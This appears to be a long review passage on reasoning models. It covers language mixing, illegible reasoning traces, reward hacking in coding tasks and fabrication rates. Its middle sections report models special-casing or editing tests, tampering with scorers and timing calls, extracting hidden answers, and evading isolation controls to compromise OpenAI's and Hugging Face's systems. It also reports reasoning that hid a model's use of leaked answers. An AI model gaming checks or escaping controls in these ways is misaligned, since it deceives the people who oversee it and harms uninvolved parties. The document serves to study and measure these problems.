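*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of the habit. It covers twelve models: R1, six smaller models distilled from it (trained to imitate its outputs), four models from Alibaba's Qwen team, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The test problems were logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, in six languages and at seven levels of difficulty, from two characters to eight, and multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages on 18 subjects.

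The researchers used software to identify the language of each line in a trace, then calculated the entropy of the trace's mix of languages. Entropy is zero if every line is in the same language and grows as the lines spread more evenly over several. On the puzzles, R1's entropy was 0.02 for English prompts and 0.08 for Chinese ones, but 0.22 for Hindi and 0.48 for French. Mixing generally increased with difficulty. In the largest distilled model, entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.39 on college mathematics. Final answers, the part that training usually rewards, mostly stayed in the language of the prompt.

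Counting by line can miss language mixing within a sentence. The software was often unsure about lines that mixed languages or consisted mostly of symbols, and the researchers classed these as unknown. One Chinese word in an English sentence would therefore barely affect the score, so R1's 0.02 doesn't rule out this kind of mixing. Mathematics also has many lines of symbols, which may account for some of its higher scores.

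To test whether the choice of language matters, Wang and colleagues restricted the reasoning traces of three distilled models to certain scripts by blocking tokens from all others. They did not restrict the final answers. The table gives the average percentage of puzzles the three models solved (Han is the Chinese script).

| Prompt language | No restriction | Own script only | Latin only | Han only |
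|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 |
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 |

The large gains for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese seem to come from reasoning in a language the model handles well, not from switching languages itself. Blocking Chinese characters on English prompts lowered the score by one point, but these models rarely switched out of English on those prompts, so there was little to block. Combining scripts usually gave no advantage over the best single script. One model was an exception, solving 81% of the Arabic puzzles when limited to Arabic and Chinese characters, compared with 35% when unrestricted.

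Evidence on whether mixing languages helps is thin and conflicting. DeepSeek's small loss in coding performance with less mixing suggests a slight benefit, but Wang and colleagues cite work by Xie and others in which responses to logic puzzles were more accurate without mixing.

They also examined the models with the logit lens, which translates the intermediate activations at each layer into the token that layer would predict. When the largest distilled model worked on Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated most of its layers, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few. From the easiest puzzles to the hardest, the share of Latin script rose from 77% to 92% inside the model and from under 1% to 63% in the written trace. For Arabic and Hindi prompts in three models, the correlations between internal and written script ranged from 0.72 to nearly 1.

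These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only seven points, one per difficulty level, and any two quantities that change steadily with difficulty would correlate strongly. The easiest puzzles are more informative. On those, the model wrote 99% of its trace in Hindi's script while its internal layers already favored Latin script. Earlier studies that Wang and colleagues cite found the same preference in Llama models, the family this model comes from. The preference therefore seems to predate the reasoning training, as the small-update argument would predict.

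The researchers also compared three distilled models with the models they were built from. Entropy rose from 0.10 to 0.18 in the first pair, from 0.17 to 0.26 in the second and from 0.07 to 0.23 in the third. The original models already mixed languages, and distillation made them do it more. But distillation is supervised fine-tuning, and DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had filtered mixed-language traces out of the training examples. The distilled models probably learned to reason in Chinese and English, the main languages of the examples, and fell back on them when a prompt came in French or Hindi, rather than copying the mixing from the examples.

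Both descriptions are probably partly right for R1-Zero. V3-Base could already write in two languages, and the small-model experiment suggests that reinforcement learning made it more likely to mix them within one trace, which would be reweighting. Wang and colleagues did not test R1-Zero because they lacked the resources, and they did not trace how language mixing arose during training.

### Jose's study of illegible reasoning

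A bilingual reader can follow a reasoning trace that switches between English and Chinese, but there are some traces that no reader can understand. Illegible traces are a problem because many researchers hope to catch misbehavior by monitoring what models write as they reason, which works only if the writing makes sense.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) measured how legible the reasoning was in 14 models. He used GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder. Ten of the models were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ (a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen team), a large Qwen3 model and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The others were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. GPT-4o scored the legibility of the traces, with higher scores meaning the text was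 harder to follow.

R1 averaged 4.30, and 29.4% of its traces scored above 7. Jose found that R1-Zero and QwQ also often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters, then returned to coherent prose for the final answer. DeepSeek-V3 almost never did this, and the Claude models' traces stayed readable. One R1 trace on a chemistry question began with ordinary working but had deteriorated into strings such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" shortly before the answer. Traces tended to deteriorate toward the end, and they were less legible on harder questions even after Jose adjusted for length.

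Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause, mainly because DeepSeek-V3 wrote legibly. He described V3 as the base model for R1 and R1-Zero, but both started from V3-Base. V3 was also trained from V3-Base, with its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so his comparison can't show how V3-Base would have written on these questions.

To test whether the illegible text helped QwQ answer, he cut each trace at the point where its score reached 6 and made the model answer from the legible part alone. Accuracy fell by 53%, and the number of incorrect answers rose by 36%. (Both figures would hold if QwQ had solved about 40% of the questions with full traces and 19% with shortened ones, ignoring partly correct answers.) The result shows that QwQ needed something after the cut, but this wasn't necessarily the gibberish, because the cut also removed the readable passages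 that followed and stopped the model before it had finished reasoning.

In a second test, Jose drew 100 answers from QwQ for each question and, within each question, correlated the legibility of the trace with whether the answer was right. More legible traces led to right answers more often on some questions and less often on others, and the average correlation was close to zero (0.061). Jose took this as evidence against the most worrying explanation, that models were inventing a compressed private code, because such a code should have improved their answers.

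Jose's preferred explanation was "vestigial reasoning." Some tokens in a successful trace carry no reasoning but happen to lead the model to its next useful step, and reinforcement learning strengthens them along with the rest. Over time, these tokens could displace ordinary language without improving the model. The mechanism is plausible given how DeepSeek's algorithm assigns credit, but neither of Jose's tests distinguishes it from damage caused by unstable training.

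### The re-run

All these explanations hold only if the gibberish came from the models themselves. Jose had reached them through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to competing hosting companies. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) recalls using R1 extensively through the same service and seeing long, fluent traces even on hard questions. Badly configured hosts, however, would sometimes make R1 produce "token soup", words that seem to come at random from the model's vocabulary. Jose's examples looked like that, and not like the traces of OpenAI's o3, which become strange in a more patterned way.

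The re-run used Jose's code, the same 100 questions with three answers to each, and the same judge. It changed only the hosting company, which had been Targon. By the time of the re-run, only Novita and Azure still offered R1 on OpenRouter, and Azure often returned empty answers, so nostalgebraist used Novita. The Targon column is a recount from Jose's files.

| R1 on 100 GPQA questions | Targon | Novita |
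|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and only three scored exactly 5. The judge criticized those three for problems such as repetitive explanations and difficult chemical notation. In the recount, Targon's share of highly illegible traces was lower than the 29.4% Jose had published. nostalgebraist couldn't explain the discrepancy, but it doesn't affect the comparison.

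Legibility alone can't prove which company ran R1 properly, since a faulty setup could in principle produce tidier text than the real model, so accuracy matters too. With about 300 answers from each company, the four-point rise in correct answers could be due to chance, but the fall in incorrect ones is less likely to be. On the questions where Targon's traces had been least legible, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. That gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because choosing the questions on which Targon did worst favors Novita. Even so, a version of R1 that writes more clearly and makes fewer mistakes is very likely closer to the model DeepSeek released. The re-run could not include a comparison with DeepSeek's own service, which no longer offers R1.

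The re-run did not identify the fault. Both companies apparently served R1 in the same compressed format, with eight bits per parameter, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference. It is also odd that Targon's final answers were coherent, since a serving fault would be expected to damage those too, and nostalgebraist had seen token soup in final answers on other occasions.

Jose replied that the case was pretty convincing, that faulty serving had contaminated his results, and that the paper did not support some of its claims with good evidence. He added that, according to other readers, the judge had given high illegibility scores to some traces that were merely hard to follow. He still thought illegible text might help a model reach an answer, even if clear text would have helped more. The critic who did the re-run agreed, having meant only that the gibberish was no better than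 legible reasoning would have been.

### What survives

R1 writes readable traces on hard science questions when a company serves it properly, so the claim that it often writes gibberish does not hold. Very long texts may be an exception. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 could produce nonsensical text when its input or its own reasoning grew too long. This finding is independent of Jose's, but anyone relying on it should check how the model was served, since poor serving could also explain the nonsense.

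However, R1's readable traces don't show that outcome-based reinforcement learning has no effect on a model's language. Marjanović and colleagues explain that DeepSeek restarted from V3-Base partway through the project and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces generated by an earlier version of R1. DeepSeek had filtered those traces for readability, and only 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning followed. R1's own weights therefore went through far less reinforcement learning than R1-Zero's, and they had first been trained on readable text.

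Jose's mistake doesn't affect DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero, which concerns the company's own model. The account is vague about how common the problems were, but DeepSeek had little reason to invent defects in its own product, and its next steps suggest that the problems were real. To reuse R1-Zero's traces as training examples, it discarded those with repetition or mixed languages, then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the rest in a more natural style and translate the reasoning into the language of the question. The next model began with supervised training and had a reward for language consistency, but DeepSeek still called its output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read".

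Jose's results for QwQ are in between. Both the truncation test and the correlation of 0.061 come from that model. He thinks the Qwen models depend less on the choice of hosting company than R1 does, but he isn't confident of this, and the re-run didn't include them. If some of QwQ's gibberish also came from bad serving, the near-zero correlation would mix two kinds of illegible text and be weak evidence about either. The QwQ experiments are worth repeating before anyone relies on their results.

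They also matter to a wider dispute over whether outcome rewards make illegible reasoning the default, because R1's scores from Targon can no longer count as evidence that outcome rewards have this effect.

Jose later said he should have first tested the model's abilities on each host, a lesson that applies to anyone who studies open-weight models through other companies' servers. He recalled avoiding hosts that OpenRouter marked as compressing the model, but his configuration requested a compressed version from Targon, and the labels would not have revealed the fault in any case. If R1 scores well below DeepSeek's published results on a host, that host is running a damaged model, and the damage may explain any strangeness in its text. Long reasoning traces probably make the effect of the damage worse, because an early error stays in the text the model continues from.

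The same doubt applies to the R1-Zero scores in Jose's study, which also came through OpenRouter. The re-run covered only R1, although nostalgebraist had been skeptical of both results from the start. A convincing test of R1-Zero would first reproduce a known result, such as the 75.8% that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for it on GPQA with the answer options included. It would then run V3-Base as the baseline, on the same server and with the same questions and judge.

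## Test special-casing and cheating in released coding models

The evidence that reasoning models cheat on coding tasks is less exposed to the error that undermined Jose's study, because a badly configured server can turn clear text into gibberish but is unlikely to produce working code that passes tests by cheating. Developers also found some of this evidence in their own training runs, where no outside host could have distorted the results.

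### How a model special-cases a test

Suppose a model has to write a function that recognizes leap years, and the project has three tests. The function should return true for 2024 and false for 2023 and 1900. A first attempt that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 fails on 1900. The model can then fix it in either of these ways:

```python
# General solution
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

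# Special-cased solution
def is_leap_year(year):
    if year == 1900:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Both solutions pass all three tests. The general solution applies the calendar's rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The special-cased solution hard-codes the expected value for 1900 and wrongly classifies 2100 as a leap year.

A general solution and a special-cased one both get a reward of 1 if they pass the tests, so training makes both more likely. On a hard problem, special-casing can even earn a higher average reward, for example if a model's general solutions pass one time in five and its special-cased ones pass almost every time.

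A test for 2100 would catch this function, but not one that also special-cased 2100. Developers can hide some tests from the model, which helps as long as the model can't find them. But a coding agent, a model that runs commands and edits files by itself, often works in the same folders as the tests, so it can read the expected values, edit the tests or change the program that runs them. These are all forms of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task the developer meant to reward.

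### Hacks that developers found during training

Anthropic reported special-casing in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model usually did this by returning the expected test values directly, but sometimes it changed the tests to match its code's output. It typically resorted to special-casing after several general solutions had failed, particularly when tests contradicted each other or edge cases didn't fit a general approach. It often marked the special case with a comment, so a user who read the code would usually have noticed.

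The card attributes this behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Anthropic was in a good position to know, because its automated classifiers found the pattern in training transcripts. But the card gives no rate for the behavior and no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning. User testing missed the behavior, which is infrequent in normal use, and so did a search through the model's reasoning in 9,833 varied conversations. Anthropic says that changes to training made special-casing much rarer before launch, and it advises developers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for long cycles of editing and testing a single file.

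Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check. In a separate experiment, Anthropic added grader code that revealed an answer to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the revealed answer, its reasoning never acknowledged using the code.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) describes hacking during the reinforcement learning of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. In its coding tasks, the model had to add features to a project so that all the tests passed. During training, GPT-4o read the model's attempts, including the reasoning, and flagged signs of cheating.

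Two hacks spread to nearly every training environment. In one, the model exploited a bug that let it exit before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised an exception that makes testing software skip a test. Baker and colleagues say training quickly reinforces general hacks like these once they emerge. The rate of each hack fell sharply after the team patched the bug behind it.

The spread of the hacks within one run is good evidence that outcome rewards caused it, since the hacks earned reward and only reinforcement learning was changing the model. The drop in hacks after the patch is weaker evidence, because a patch closes the loophole even if the model keeps trying to use it. The drop therefore doesn't show how quickly the model unlearned the habit.

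Other hacks worked only on particular problems. The model wrote placeholder functions where the tests covered little, decompiled files that still contained the reference solution, and extracted expected values from test files. It created its own version of a whole library such as pandas to overwrite the functions that checked its work. In one attempt, it reasoned that a genuine solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the result by making a verification function always return true.

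People also write placeholder functions and skip tests, so the base model had probably seen many of these hacks in human code. Baker and colleagues' explanation relies on this. They argue that once a model has written that a task looks hard and that it might skip some tests, a hack is a more natural continuation than a genuine fix. On this account, the model learned both the hack and the reasoning that leads to it in pretraining, and reinforcement learning made them frequent.

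The GPT-4o monitor caught 95% of instances of the two widespread hacks when it could read the model's reasoning, but only 60% when it could see just the model's actions and outputs. Outside evaluators often can't see the reasoning, so they probably undercount hacks.

### METR's tests of o3

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, evaluated early versions of OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini summarizes the results. METR detected attempts at reward hacking in roughly 1% of all task attempts, but the rate varied across tasks. On a task to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs. For example, it replaced the calls to the timing functions so that the recorded running time was tiny and the score implausibly high.

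With only 24 runs, the true rate on this task could plausibly be between about 7% and 42%, but even the low end is well above the overall average. On this task, o3 could access the scoring function and falsify a number that the score depended on. A 1% average over many tasks is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave on a task where cheating is easy. METR scored successful hacks as failures. The card includes no rate for a non-reasoning model on the same task.

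### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that no honest solution can pass, because ordinary tests can't separate cheats from solutions. It adapts LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real software projects. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, so a function whose correct answer is 2 might have to return 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input. The instructions tell models to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any flaw they find, so any pass counts as cheating.

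GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight coding model, mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some solutions counted how often the tests had called a function and changed the result accordingly, which can pass two tests that require different outputs for the same input.

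The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models cheated on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt asked for a function that followed the specification and passed all tests, so in some cases the models were arguably obeying half of a contradictory instruction. But both models also cheated on more than 85% of the tasks when the prompt asked only for code that followed the specification, so the contradiction can't be the whole explanation.

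Cheating also fell when Zhong and colleagues let the models stop and flag a task for human attention. GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but hurt performance on the original tasks.

These percentages measure how often a model breaks a rule when it can't pass the tests otherwise, not how often it cheats in everyday programming, where tests usually agree with the specification. They also depend on skill, since a model has to be able to make its cheat work, and more capable models generally had higher rates.

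### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

By June 2026, cheating was common enough to make METR's (2026) estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly useless. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

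| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Each way of handling cheating has a problem. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows because it didn't finish an honest attempt. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

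METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It believes its prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. METR also reported that the model reasoned substantially about the evaluation environment, a habit related to metagaming. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

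Analyses of cheating cover only the cheating that evaluators detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids false positives on its 89 command-line tasks by recording a hack only when an agent touches a particular admin folder. The benchmark misses agents that cheat in other ways, so its rates are lower bounds.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, this kind of behavior had consequences outside the company running the evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one was an unreleased internal research model comparable in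 scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR over six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In Greenblatt's summary, the agents quickly found a general way to cheat on the evaluation, then spent days trying to make its scorer accept the cheats. OpenAI's technical report, in its lessons for alignment, calls reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations".

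The agents kept working on the scorer even though no reward was reinforcing them, since an evaluation normally doesn't update a model. Grader-directed behavior can evidently last for days outside training and harm people uninvolved in the task. The incident isn't enough to determine where the behavior came from, because nobody ran comparable models without reinforcement learning under the same conditions. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether the misbehavior in such cases can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs.

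### What links the cheating to reinforcement learning

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison of coding agents with and without heavy reinforcement learning. Thaman tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Unlike ImpossibleBench's tasks, every job had an honest solution, but shortcuts were also available. In one run, o3 was supposed to search a large log for certain records, but it found an index made for the grader and copied the answers. In another, R1-Zero read the grading program, saw that it only looked for certain files and fields, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

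Each job also had a hard version with more data, tighter limits and decoys, but the same shortcuts. For seven of the models, the table shows the percentage of standard jobs solved and the percentage of runs with an exploit.

| Model | Solved | Exploits, standard | Exploits, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
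| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero are the most informative pair because they share a base model. R1-Zero's exploit rate was about 23 times V3's. It also solved slightly more jobs, so it was probably not a badly degraded version of V3. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but notes that it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

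As in Jose's study, V3 is a poor stand-in for V3-Base, because V3's later training taught it to follow instructions, which R1-Zero never learned to do. Comparing V3 with R1-Zero therefore doesn't show how much R1-Zero's training changed the rate of shortcuts. If V3-Base takes shortcuts in 10% of runs, R1-Zero's training barely changed the rate, and V3's training eliminated most of them. If V3-Base takes them in 0.1% of runs, R1-Zero's training multiplied the rate more than a hundredfold.

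Thaman gives V3 exploit rates of 0.4% to 0.8% in each of the four job families, which is hard to reconcile with the stated design. Each family has ten instances with six steps each, and there are 35 chains of linked jobs across all families. A family could then have at most 95 scored results, so a single exploit would put its rate above 1%. The published figures may be weighted averages or include further runs. This discrepancy is too small to erase the overall gap, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

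Even if V3-Base exploited as rarely as V3 and reinforcement learning caused the entire gap, the change would add only about 0.3 nats to KL(trained ‖ base) for a complete job.

The rate also rises among OpenAI's models, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. Similarly, in *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-4.1, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, cheated so rarely on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks that Zhong and colleagues had only 13 attempts to classify. Neither comparison separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of capability, since the newer reasoning models are also better programmers. But capability can't be the full explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most jobs in Thaman's test and had no recorded exploits on the standard versions. That model was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the amount of reinforcement learning alone doesn't determine the rate. Later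 training may have suppressed the behavior.

Thaman presents Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as another pair in which the reasoning-oriented model cheats more, with rates of 3.9% for 3.7 Sonnet and zero for Sonnet 4.5. That reading is strained, because Sonnet 4.5 is the later model and the comparison doesn't establish that it had less reinforcement learning. An improvement in Anthropic's training could explain the difference just as well.

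Harder jobs, where a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, increased the cheating rate of all 13 models. This agrees with Anthropic's observation that Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased tests after repeated failures. Difficulty can't explain the gap between V3 and R1-Zero, because both were given the same jobs.

The agent scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and files around the model, has a large effect on absolute cheating rates, as *ImpossibleBench* showed with its strict prompt. When Thaman protected the grading files and checked intermediate steps, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with no significant loss in successful jobs. But Thaman ran both DeepSeek models in the same scaffold, so the scaffold doesn't explain why one cheated much more. At most, R1-Zero may have reacted differently to the same prompt because it had never learned to follow instructions.

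Pretraining is the hardest explanation to rule out, because none of these benchmarks or reports compares a raw base model with its reinforced version on the same coding tasks. This is partly because base models are poorly suited to long tasks with tools, but short programming problems are more feasible. Researchers could give V3-Base and R1-Zero the conflicting LiveCodeBench tests, with the same worked examples in both prompts and many attempts per problem, and count how often each model's code passes. A third model, trained from V3-Base on example solutions alone, would help separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of learning to attempt tasks at all. Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence that reinforcement learning plays a causal role is the spread of hacks within OpenAI's training run and experiments that deliberately train models on exploitable tasks.

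## Fabrication rates in reasoning models

When R1-Zero submitted invented accuracy figures in Thaman's benchmark, it was both cheating and fabricating, which means presenting invented content as fact. Models fabricate by making false statements about the world, such as naming the wrong university for a politician, or false claims about their own actions, such as reporting the output of code they had no way to run. AI companies usually call false statements about the world "hallucinations".

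False facts and false claims of having run code probably have different causes. A model's rate of false facts depends on how much it knows and how readily it answers when it doesn't know. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for a false claim of having run code, because the text the model is continuing normally includes a record of what it did.

### The PersonQA results

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it published a system card with their hallucination rates alongside those of o1, an earlier reasoning model. The rates were measured on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. OpenAI has since labeled the system in that card as no longer in production, so the scores describe a past generation of models.

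| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA, neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA, neither | 9% | 0% | 1% |

The "neither" rows are 100% minus the published rates, and presumably consist mostly of questions the model declined to answer. The subtraction assumes that both rates are shares of all questions. The card describes the tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but then the two PersonQA rates should add up to 100%, and they don't.

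OpenAI says o3 makes more accurate claims and more hallucinated ones because it makes more claims overall. The PersonQA figures fit this explanation. For every 100 questions, o3 answered about 29 more than o1 did, which added 12 correct answers and 17 wrong ones. Of these additional answers, 41% were correct, compared with 75% of o1's answers, as one would expect if o1 had been skipping the questions it was least likely to get right. The share of wrong answers among the questions each model attempted rose from 25% to 36%, a much smaller increase than the doubling of the headline hallucination rate.

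o3 did better than o1 on PersonQA if a wrong answer does less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and worse if it does more.

The explanation doesn't work for o4-mini, which attempted fewer questions than o3 and got 57% of its answers wrong. OpenAI says this is expected because smaller models know less, and that more research is needed to understand the difference between o1 and o3. Its table can't show that reasoning training raised the fabrication rate, because all three models went through large-scale reinforcement learning, including o1, which had the lowest rate on both tests.

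### How abstaining less changes the rate

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 50% chance on each of 30, and a 10% chance on each of the other 30. The table shows what happens as the model answers more of the questions while these chances stay the same.

| Questions it answers | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of attempts |
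|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 it knows well | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| Those and the 30 coin flips | 51 | 19 | 27% |
| All 100 | 54 | 46 | 46% |

The hallucination rate rises from 4% to 46% of all questions, and accuracy also rises. Answering the hardest 30 questions adds three right answers and 27 wrong ones, yet a ranking by accuracy alone would put that version of the model first. A hallucination rate therefore means little without the accuracy and abstention rates.

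### Why outcome rewards favor guessing

Most outcome rewards give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p for guessing and 0 for saying "I don't know", so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of c, the expected reward for guessing is p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty three times as large, only when it is more than 75% sure.

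DeepSeek's algorithm makes "I don't know" less likely, just as it does a wrong answer, but only on problems that some attempts solve. Training therefore doesn't directly discourage abstaining on problems the model can never solve. If the model abstains less on those problems too, the change must have spread from problems where guessing sometimes works.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) applied outcome-based reinforcement learning to four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, but in the standard version of the training all the problems were solvable, so that reply never earned a reward. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions: 600 mathematics word problems, 1,032 factual questions such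 as where all aliens are located, and 246 competition problems altered to make them unsolvable.

Refusals fell substantially for all four models on all three tests. One instruction-tuned Qwen model answered "I don't know" to 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Only reinforcement learning separates the two measurements, so this is better causal evidence than any comparison of released models. However, the models did not abstain especially often before training, and the test counted only the exact phrase in the required format, so it would have missed responses that pointed out the flaw in other words.

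Shi and colleagues also ran the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unsolvable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows how often each model gave that reply after training.

| Model | Word problems, standard | Word problems, with 10% unsolvable | Factual questions, standard | Factual questions, with 10% unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
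| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Running the same algorithm on a slightly different set of problems produced nearly opposite behavior in the three larger models. The change carried over to factual questions even though all the training problems were mathematical. The smallest model learned to abstain reliably only when at least 30% of the problems were unsolvable. It may have written "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce that response, which would be another case of the sampling limit.

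The improvement usually came with a loss of a few points of accuracy on solvable problems, and up to ten points on one set of 40. Part of that loss may come from flawed training data. Shi and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, rewrite solvable problems into unsolvable ones, but only 87% of the rewrites they checked by hand were correct, so some of the training probably rewarded refusing problems that had answers.

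These experiments are about questions without answers, whereas every PersonQA question presumably has one. The mixed reward makes "I don't know" the better choice when the chance that a problem is unsolvable exceeds the model's chance of solving it. It still gives nothing for admitting ignorance on a solvable problem, so a model that has forgotten someone's birthplace would do best to guess. The results show that outcome rewards can reduce abstention, but they can't show how much of o3's PersonQA rate came from this effect.

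### DeepSeek-R1 against V3

Comparisons of R1 and V3 on several kinds of factual task give conflicting results. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) tested both models on short factual questions. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) tested them on six benchmarks that require long answers, using software to split each answer into claims and check them against web searches. *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, by Vectara, a company that sells tools for generating text from documents, measured how many of the models' summaries of short articles contained something the article didn't support. Vectara scored the summaries with its own detector and with pairs of general-purpose language models.

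| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA, correct answers | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| Long answers, claims that were supported | 55.0% | 44.7% |
| Summaries with unsupported content, Vectara's detector | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| Summaries with unsupported content, language models as judges | 2.0–3.0% | 3.1–4.4% |

R1 did better than V3 on short questions and worse on everything longer. In the long answers it gave fewer correct facts than V3 (27.0 per answer against 30.7), so OpenAI's explanation for o3 doesn't fit R1. It does fit QwQ, which gave more correct facts than the non-reasoning Qwen model (27.3 against 21.9), but had a smaller share of its claims supported (38.3% against 51.4%). Chen and colleagues did not have people check these scores, which depend on how well the software finds and judges evidence.

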